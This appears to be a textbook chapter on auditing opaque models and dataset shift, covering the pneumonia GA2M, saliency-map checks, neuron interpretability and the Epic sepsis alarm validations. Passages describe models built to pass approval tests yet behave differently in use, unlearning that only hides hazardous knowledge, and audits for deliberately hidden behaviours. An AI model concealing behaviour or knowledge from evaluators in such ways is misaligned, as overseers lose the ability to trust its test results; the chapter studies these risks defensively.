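Each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age, and can take any shape the data support. Each $f_{ij}$ depends on two inputs, and a reviewer can view it as a coloured map. The training procedure first finds the best sum of single curves. It then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they explain the remaining errors and keeps the ten most useful. The finished model has 56 terms.

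| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The old networks' lead of about 0.02 in AUC over logistic regression would put them at roughly 0.86, about level with the GA2M. With around 470 deaths in the test set, a single AUC has a standard error of about 0.01. Comparisons on the same patients are more precise, but the exact order of the best models is still uncertain. A more cautious reading is that the GA2M's readability did not measurably reduce its AUC.

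The GA2M outperforms logistic regression partly because its curves are more detailed. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided age into ten ranges and treated the other measurements similarly. When the GA2M used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Reading and editing a curve

The model's scores are on a logarithmic scale, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The constant $\beta_0$ is about −2.1, which corresponds to the average death rate. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, so being young lowers the risk. It crosses zero at about 70, reaches +0.35 at 86 and then levels off. The temperature curve adds 1 or more for a fever above 41.5 °C. An 86-year-old with such a fever, whose other terms are all zero, scores −2.1 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.75, a 32 percent chance of dying.

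A reviewer can question details as well as the general trend. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Retirement and a change of health insurance might explain the jump at 67. The one at 86 might occur because doctors treat the very old differently, or it could be chance. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the data to put error bars on each curve, and the bars are wider at 86. The curve also drops after 100, almost certainly because the data contain few patients of that age.

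The model's heart rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient in the data has a recorded rate in that range. Staff apparently considered those rates normal and entered zero, as they did for 91 percent of patients. If a hospital later connected the model to a bedside monitor that reports the true rate, most patients would fall in the range where the model has no data, a problem that tests on the original records would never reveal.

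The asthma term has only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for everyone else. Suppose asthma contributes −0.3. A patient who is average in all other respects then gets a predicted risk of 8.3 percent. Setting the term to zero raises this to 10.9 percent, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 14.2 percent. The other 55 terms stay the same. The edit is easy to make, but its size is hard to justify. Zero treats a patient with asthma as average, which is still too optimistic for someone at home. The data contain too few untreated asthma patients to estimate a better value, so an expert has to choose one.

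Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appear to lower the risk. They suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive treatment. The researchers in the 1990s study had not noticed either pattern, although the evidence was in their data. Those who feared that the networks had learned other dangerous rules were probably right.

### What opacity blocks

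Doctors can do the equivalent of a code walk-through on the additive model by examining its 56 graphs. A neural network can't be reviewed this way, because each unit in its first layer multiplies the asthma input by a different weight and combines it with the other 45 inputs, and the next layer combines the results again. A requirement such as "asthma must never lower the predicted risk" can be traced to one graph in the additive model but involves all the parameters of the network at once, so the network lacks the traceability that safety standards call for.

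Opacity also makes it harder to find the cause of a failure. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model, on 195,901 patients, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It gave one patient a 93 percent risk, mainly because of the patient's total number of earlier hospital stays (40) and the number in the past year (19). If that patient does not return, a reviewer knows which terms to question, whereas with a neural network the reviewer would have only the patient's record and the predicted risk.

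The most serious difficulty may be judging whether a repair is complete. If developers delete the asthma input and retrain a network, it can partly reconstruct that information from related inputs such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. The additive model has the same weakness when retrained, because the curves of related inputs change to make up for the missing one, but a reviewer can compare the old and new curves. With a network, the developers can only test again on data from the same misleading records.

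Readability also has limits. The readmission model has 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms. A reviewer who spent one minute on each term's graph would finish the pneumonia model in about an hour and the readmission model in 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by importance and note that often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient. Sorting helps a doctor with a single case, but a rare and dangerous term could remain far down the list for years.

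### Rudin's case against explanations

Developers usually keep an opaque model and add a second method to explain its outputs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this perpetuates bad practice and could cause catastrophic harm. She recommends that, for decisions with serious consequences, developers instead build models that people can understand directly.

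The objection to explanations is that they are either unnecessary or unreliable. If an explanation matched the model on every input, it would be a readable model of equal accuracy, and the hospital could use it instead. Otherwise, it is wrong about some inputs, and its readers do not know which. An explanation that reproduces 95 percent of a model's decisions would be wrong for about 218 of the 4,352 patients in the pneumonia test set. These are likely to be the unusual patients a safety reviewer most needs to know about, because a simple summary captures common cases first.

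Rudin's position would be harder to defend if readable models were much less accurate. The pneumonia results suggest that they need not be when records have a few dozen meaningful inputs. Varshney and Alemzadeh go further and accept some loss of accuracy on standard tests. These tests share the quirks of the training data, so a complex model's higher accuracy on them may come partly from patterns like the asthma rule.

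Caruana (2017) extended this lesson to all hospital models, requiring that an expert be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it, even with data from a million patients and an AUC of 0.95. Taken literally, this requirement would rule out almost every network that reads medical images.

### Explanation maps that ignore the network

For images, the most common kind of explanation is a saliency map, which marks the pixels that the network's answer supposedly depends on. Many methods calculate the map from the gradient, which attacks on image classifiers also use to choose how to change pixels. If a network labels a picture "bear" and the map highlights the snow, a reviewer has reason to suspect that the network learned to rely on the snow instead of the bear.

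Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They illustrate the idea with a model that has only two inputs:

$$f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$$

The gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so an explanation based on it changes whenever the weights change. A method that returned the brightness of the two inputs would give the same answer for every model, so it would not explain any of them.

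To apply this to real networks, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, first in the whole network and then one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a useful map should change completely. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

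According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. For a handwritten zero, most methods produced much the same map whether the network had learned from correct labels or random ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among the methods that failed. Their maps can still look convincing because they trace the object's outlines, which are in the picture whatever the network has learned.

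How badly a method fails depends partly on how one measures similarity, since some maps that looked nearly identical differed on certain numerical measures. Passing only rules out maps that have nothing to do with the network. A map that passes may still mislead, and even a faithful one shows only where the evidence lies. If a map highlights a pedestrian, the reviewer still cannot tell whether the network responded to the person's shape or to an orange jacket.

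### Images and testing

One objection to Rudin is that readable models may not exist for images. An additive model works because each input has its own meaning. An age of 86 means the same thing in every record, but the brightness of pixel 70,000 means nothing by itself, since a pedestrian can appear anywhere in the picture. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, an additive model would need a curve for each value and would have about 11 billion possible pairs to consider, and none of these would correspond to anything a reviewer could recognise.

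Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where readable models could replace opaque ones. Such a model might label a picture "bird" and show which part it matched to the beak in a stored photograph. A reviewer can check whether the two look alike, but a network still determines what counts as a match, so the design only reduces the opacity.

Another reply is that thorough testing matters more than understanding. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. Salay and Czarnecki's scores also suggest that opacity hardly affects testing. The pneumonia case partly supports this view. A tester could have checked the neural networks for the asthma rule by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in each record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. Repeating this check for all 46 inputs would be quick, and a doctor could review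 the results much as they would review the additive model's curves.

The method works less well for patterns nobody thought to look for. Pregnancy is not among the 46 inputs, so a network could have learned about it only through a combination such as sex, age and some other sign. A tester would have to check 15,180 combinations of three inputs, with many values for each. Photographs have no single input for a condition that a tester could switch on or off.

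Drug trials are also a poor comparison, because they assign treatment randomly. In the pneumonia records, doctors had chosen treatment to suit each patient's condition, so testing the model on more such records would have further confirmed the asthma rule. A proper trial of the model would have shown that the rule was unsafe, but only by sending patients with asthma home.

### A theorem about test results

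Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) prove in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that a reliable model and a compromised one can score identically on every measure calculated from the data used for approval, including accuracy and the quality of their confidence estimates, and still behave very differently in use.

The proof takes a reliable model with score *s*(*x*) and adds an input *v* that is always zero in the approval data, such as a sensor channel that becomes active only under stress:

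$$s'(x)=s(x)+W\,v(x)$$

The two models give the same outputs as long as *v* is zero, so no statistic computed from those outputs can distinguish them. When *v* becomes 1 in use, the second model's score jumps by *W*, and a large enough *W* changes its answers. Anyone who inspects how the score depends on *v* can see the difference immediately. A second theorem covers inputs that vary slightly in the approval data, where the two models' test results are nearly identical.

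Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that approval requires access to a model's internals. They propose auditing the model on the supplier's premises or depositing its weights with a third party if the supplier offers only the outputs.

The conclusion goes further than the proof, because the theorem covers only statistics from the approval data. A tester who deliberately sets *v* to 1 will find the fault without reading the weights. The researchers also claim only that their example shows the problem can exist, not that it is common. Their argument still supports the old principle that a test provides no evidence about conditions it leaves out. Access to the internals can show the tester which conditions to add, provided that someone knows what the model ought to depend on. A doctor knows this for a named input such as asthma, but somebody first has to find out what a network's internal unit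 represents before making that judgment.

### Reading single neurons

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute, aims to find this out. A neuron is one of the network's simple computing units, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Early studies found many neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, so researchers trained a second network to split the activations into cleaner "features". According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, this approach had disappointed by 2025. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and in practical uses such as lie detection the approach generally did no better than simpler methods.

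In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the detour had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* explains that, on the new reading, the neuron detects the pointed, V-shaped outlines that both share.

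Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a "neuron pole", and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata's result on the image model InceptionV1 matters more for camera-based safety systems. After some ordinary improvements to the model's architecture, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, whereas Cammarata had earlier found almost none that were.

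Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the reader ignores. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi warns against comparing the 90 percent with the 1.7 percent that an earlier project led by Cammarata reported in 2023, because the two numbers measure different things. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison for the older model GPT-2 XL, where the share rose from 1.7 percent to about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons.

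Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and considers the essay "not a significant update to the big picture". More important for safety, he objects that knowing part of what each neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs.

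*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more systematic measurements in November. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied in a newer Qwen model, and a second model used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a given passage. The predictions were right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. If a neuron responds to one passage in 1,000 and the second model wrongly predicts a response to 5 percent of the rest, about 50 of its 51 positive predictions will be false.

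In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron with a simulation based on its description. This recovered 73 percent of the performance that a replacement could have restored. The test covered only strong activations, which the researchers found had most of the effect. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron has the same effect on inputs that look unrelated, promoting the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Facts were spread across neurons, and making the model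 get one wrong usually required changing many of them. The neurons involved mostly represented related concepts, so a reader could still follow them.

A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined language models that developers had retrained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, although a test of the models' answers would have counted these repairs as successful. The models' neurons helped to show how the knowledge was hidden. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in retrained models, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for that purpose.

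### What an assessor could sign

A safety assessor can sign off a review of the pneumonia model's curves. The record would list the 56 terms, the doctor who examined each one, and any edits with the reasons for them. By signing, the assessor would confirm that they know the rule the model applies. It takes a separate medical judgement to decide whether that rule suits patients who are sent home, and Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, not causes.

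Neuron descriptions do not yet support such a signature. A safety case needs claims about specific hazards, for instance that no sign of earlier intensive treatment lowers a patient's predicted risk. "About 90 percent of neurons have one main job" describes the network in general, and the hazard may lie in the other neurons. In GPT-2 XL, 30 percent of the neurons would be about 92,000. No standard defines how good a description must be or how much of a network may stay unexplained. The 2026 studies also mostly cover language models, which differ considerably from a pedestrian detector or a hospital risk score.

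Examining a network's internals is already useful for finding faults, even if the resulting explanation is not correct everywhere. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes a tool that maps what groups of neurons in an image classifier respond to. The map suggested that the classifier recognised woks partly by the noodles in them. The researchers then added noodles to the corner of other pictures and fooled the classifier 45 percent of the time. This test confirmed the fault, so the researchers did not have to trust the map. Rudin's dilemma matters little here, because a wrong explanation would only have led to a wasted test.

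When a search of this kind finds nothing, the assessor needs to know how often such searches find faults that exist. Developers could measure this by planting known faults in copies of a network and asking auditors to find them without being told what they are. If the auditors found all of 59 independent faults, the assessor could be 95 percent confident that the method catches at least 95 percent of faults of that kind. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Developers could check this with the pneumonia data, where the additive model has already exposed suspicious patterns for asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain. They could train a network on the same records and see whether auditors find these patterns unprompted.

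## A sepsis alarm that did worse in a new hospital

The pneumonia researchers trusted logistic regression because people could read and change its weights. Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, built its first sepsis alarm with a version of the same method. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic released its model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. When researchers at one of these hospitals tested the model on their own patients, it did much worse than Epic had reported.

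The model may well have done worse because of distribution shift, since Epic had developed it on patients from other hospitals. But the two tests also used different definitions of sepsis and different rules for which of the model's scores to count.

### The Michigan validation

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alarm. They counted a stay as a sepsis case if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a matching diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours.

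By this definition, 2,552 stays (7 percent) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The alarm went off in 6,971 stays (18 percent), of which only 843 (12 percent) involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 percent).

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60 percent of the patients the model missed. That leaves about 680 whom neither caught in time. The model flagged 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics. An alarm could have helped most in these cases, which made up one in every 38 stays with an alarm.

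Epic called the test hypothetical. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it said the researchers had picked a low threshold that suits a rapid response team, and that a higher one would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms. Epic added that each hospital has to tune the threshold, and that in real use the model would probably have identified the 183 patients.

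The threshold was less hypothetical than this suggests, since Michigan's own hospital used 6 and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed about two thirds of the cases and would have missed more.

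Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, offered a better defence of Epic's figures. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The two AUCs therefore measure performance against different definitions of sepsis and in different patients. Singh considers Epic's definition imprecise and of little clinical use, but does not think its analysis was wrong.

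### Which scores count

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, isolated the effect of timing by varying only the cutoff after which they ignored the model's scores. They kept the hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis the same. Across 77,582 stays at Michigan, they used the highest score from each stay up to the cutoff.

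Kamran and colleagues found an AUC of 0.87 when they counted all scores up to discharge. When they counted only scores up to the moment the patient met the sepsis criteria, the AUC was 0.62, close to the earlier result. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they stopped counting at the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

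The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so it could score well by repeating what doctors had already concluded. In 85 percent of the sepsis stays, a sign of treatment came before the patient met the criteria. But part of the drop occurred because hospitals have less information about a patient early in a stay. A comparison model that used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model fell by 0.15 over the same interval, and the larger drop is consistent with its reliance on doctors' orders.

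None of this involves distribution shift. Timing alone moved the AUC by 0.40, about twice the largest gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. It uses Sepsis-3, a standard research definition that requires a suspected infection, shown by a culture and antibiotics, and a clear worsening on a scale of organ failure. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

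In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems, all of which had retrained the second version locally. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The improvement is real, because the researchers changed only the model.

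False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could get very different results. The researchers also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the model for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

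Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, isolated the effect of the sepsis definition by scoring the same predictions against three definitions. They ran a locally trained second version of the model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals, without showing its scores to doctors. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.94 under the definition in the federal quality measure SEP-1 (2,366 cases) and 0.85 under the CDC's definition (3,881 cases).

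Dutta and colleagues also found that the AUC depended heavily on which patients they included. About 68 percent of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of these patients are easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.75 instead of 0.89. It was also 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, but it did not drop when the cutoff was the order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

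Evaluators can judge a sepsis model on a patient's whole stay or on each score separately. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) did both for a second version of the model, which had not been retrained for their three hospitals. The AUC was 0.86 for whole stays but 0.62 for predicting whether a patient would develop sepsis in the next few hours, which is what a nurse who gets an alarm wants to know. The 0.62 fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting a patient's alarms for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

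| Study | Version | What the study counted | AUC | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | Scores before sepsis | 0.63 | 12% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Scores before sepsis | 0.62 | 8% |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, retrained | Scores before sepsis, four health systems | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
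| Dutta and colleagues | 2, retrained | Same patients, three definitions of sepsis | 0.85–0.94 | 6–11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not retrained | Whole stays | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, not retrained | Each score separately | 0.62 | 4% |

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study in which outcomes may have improved with an Epic sepsis model. In that study, death rates were lower after a hospital introduced the alarm than before, but the drop could be partly due to staff diagnosing milder cases.

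### Three kinds of shift

Let *x* stand for a patient's record and *y* for whether the patient has the disease. Write *p* for the distribution in the training hospitals and *q* for the distribution in the new one. Either distribution can be split in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Statisticians name the kinds of shift after the factor that changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
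|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | A city hospital takes over rural practices and sees patients of different ages and backgrounds |
| Label shift | $p(y)$ | $p(x\mid y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter but looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | $p(y\mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | A new virus causes high fevers, so a fever is weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis |

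Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, group the causes of dataset shift into changes in a hospital's technology, its patients and people's behaviour. In one of their examples, recorded sepsis diagnoses rose when hospitals earned more for treating sepsis than for related conditions. This is formally concept shift, because the same record *x* now gets a different label *y*, although the patients are no sicker. The notation doesn't distinguish a change in the disease from a change in its definition, so researchers have to hold the definition fixed when they compare hospitals or periods.

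The best evidence that the first Epic model's performance depends on the hospital comes from a study that tested it at nine hospitals in one US network. Its AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures collected by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56 in the two hospitals where 12 percent of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in the two where fewer than 5 percent did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* adds that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other problems of very sick people.

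A model can also do worse on patients from a later period. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model that researchers trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied to patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the earlier period.

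*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alarms rose from 953 to 1,363. Nurses at Michigan complained, and the hospital switched the alarms off in April 2020.

Finlayson and colleagues, who include Singh, blame a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept shift. The 24-hospital study, which Singh also co-wrote, points to covariate shift instead, since hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. The drop in patient numbers cannot fully explain the rise in alarms. Even if everyone who stayed away was a patient who would not have triggered an alarm, the share of patients with alarms would have risen only from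 9 to 14 percent, but it reached 21 percent. The study did not measure how many alarms were right, so its results don't show whether the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed or the wards held more high-risk patients.

A comparison that seems to measure only distribution shift can also include a change in how the outcome is defined. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), a model trained on intensive care patients in the United States fell from an AUC of 0.84 to 0.67 on patients in Berlin. The Berlin records contained no culture results, so the researchers had to infer infections from at least three days of antibiotics. This substitution may explain some of the drop.

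### What prevalence does to an alarm

Under label shift, a test catches the same share of sick patients (its sensitivity) and clears the same share of healthy ones (its specificity). What changes is how far a doctor can trust an alarm. If a share π of patients have the disease, then the share of alarms that are right is

$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\text{sens}\cdot\pi}{\text{sens}\cdot\pi+(1-\text{spec})(1-\pi)}$$

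Suppose an alarm with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 90 percent monitors 1,000 patients. If 200 of them have sepsis, the alarm catches 160 and also goes off for 80 of the 800 patients without it, so 160 of 240 alarms, or 67 percent, are right. If only 50 have sepsis, the alarm catches 40 and goes off for 95 of the 950 without it, so only 40 of 135 alarms, or 30 percent, are right, even though its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged.

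The remedy is simple as long as only the prevalence has changed. Write π for the old prevalence and π′ for the new one. The hospital multiplies the odds of disease that the model gives each patient by

$$\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

The factor is 0.21 for a change from 20 to 5 percent, so a patient with a 50 percent risk under the old model now has a 17 percent risk.

Prevalence matters less in the Michigan case than one might expect. The AUC depends only on how the scores of patients with sepsis compare with those of patients without it, so a change in prevalence alone (pure label shift) cannot lower it. The first Epic model caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases and raised a false alarm in 17 percent of the other stays. For half of its alarms to be right, about a third of all patients would need to have sepsis, which is unrealistically high.

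### Reweighting the old patients

For covariate shift, developers can sometimes predict performance in a new hospital without collecting any new diagnoses. If the disease depends on the record in the same way in both places, then the expected loss of a model *h* in the new hospital is

$$R_q(h)=\mathbb E_{q}\big[L(h(x),y)\big]=\mathbb E_{p}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(h(x),y)\right]$$

Importance weighting estimates a model's error rate in a new hospital by counting each patient in the old hospital's data in proportion to how much more common such patients are in the new one. Suppose 10 percent of patients in the old hospital's data are over 75, compared with 40 percent in the new hospital. Patients over 75 then get a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4, and younger patients get 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If the model is wrong for 20 percent of patients over 75 and 5 percent of younger patients in both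 hospitals, its error rate is 6.5 percent in the old hospital, and the weighted average correctly predicts 11 percent for the new one. Developers can also use these weights in training, so that errors on patients who are more common in the new hospital count more.

With hundreds of inputs, nobody can write down *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*). The usual solution is to train a classifier to predict which hospital a record came from. If the two hospitals contribute the same number of records and the classifier gives a probability *c* that a record came from the new one, the weight is *c*/(1 − *c*).

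The method works poorly or fails when the old data contain few or no patients of some kind. If only 10 of 10,000 training records come from transplant patients, but these patients make up 20 percent of a new hospital's population, each of the 10 gets a weight of 200, and a fifth of the result depends on 10 people. A standard formula for the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 250, so the 10,000 weighted records provide about as much information as 250 equally weighted ones. If the training data had no transplant patients, *p*(*x*) would be zero for them and the weight undefined. Every sepsis model was in this position with COVID-19 patients in early 2020, and no weighting of earlier records could have supplied the missing cases. Weighting also does not help with concept shift, because the old diagnoses are then wrong for the new hospital.

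### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A hospital that tests a model on patients set aside from its own training data will usually see none of these problems. In 2018, for example, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The AUC was 0.93 on further images from both institutions, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

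Pneumonia appeared in 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images but in only about 1 percent of those from the NIH, so a network could predict the diagnosis well just by recognising the hospital. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no medical information, gives an AUC of about 0.86. A network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9 percent of the images.

To confirm the cause, Zech and colleagues selected images so that pneumonia was either equally common in both hospitals or ten times as common in one. The tenfold difference raised the score on the combined test images but did not improve results in Indiana. Machines and staff can leave similar traces in images from a single hospital. Finlayson and colleagues mention a hip fracture model that relied on which scanner and technician had produced the image.

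Testing in a second hospital exposes this kind of shortcut, but it does not tell developers which model to choose. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a problem they called underspecification, in which one training procedure can produce many models with the same test score and nothing in the data favours one over another. A model with two inputs shows how this happens:

$$h(x)=w\,x_1+(1-w)\,x_2$$

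Let $x_1$ be a sign of disease in the lungs and $x_2$ a mark left by the portable scanner that staff use for very sick patients. If the two always agree in the training data, every value of $w$ gives the same predictions on that data. In a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, only a model with $w$ near 1, which relies almost entirely on $x_1$, still works.

D'Amour and colleagues trained sets of networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Networks for detecting diabetic eye disease scored almost the same on the ordinary test images, but varied much more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Models that predicted kidney failure from hospital records differed in how they responded when the researchers altered the timing of laboratory tests. Shakhovska and colleagues deliberately built a pair of models with identical test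 results, whereas ordinary training produced such models by chance in D'Amour's study.

Both studies used networks that are small by today's standards, each trained for one task. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on huge numbers of unlabelled medical images, and hope that the variety of its data removes such shortcuts. In 2025 Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen tested ten foundation models for tissue slides. For each slide image, they looked up the images that the model represented most similarly. They counted how often these neighbours showed the same type of tissue but came from another hospital, and how often they came from the same hospital but showed a different type of tissue. All ten models strongly encoded the hospital. Only one encoded the type of tissue more strongly, and only slightly. Classifiers built on the models tended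 to confuse images from the same hospital, as Zech's experiment would suggest. Models pretrained on data from more hospitals therefore still need to be tested in a new hospital.

### What regulators expect

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and its 2022 guidance on decision support counted software that raises sepsis alarms as a device. By then, hundreds of hospitals had used the first Epic model for years without FDA review, and Singh had called for more oversight of such tools.

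Device law used to make retraining difficult, because a manufacturer needs a new review for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Without updates, a model will gradually become less suited to its patients as the patient population changes. In 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the intended changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make the changes without another review, as long as it follows the plan and the device's purpose stays the same.

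A plan may allow different changes at different sites, which would suit a sepsis model that each hospital retrains. It could require, for example, that the retrained model reach a stated sensitivity on the hospital's most recent patients without exceeding a stated number of false alarms, and that the hospital keep the old version otherwise. The plan only works for changes that someone foresaw, and in April 2020 the right response was to switch the alarm off.

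The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach. Changes that the manufacturer specified at the first assessment do not require a new assessment. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, manufacturers will also have to keep monitoring those systems after sale.

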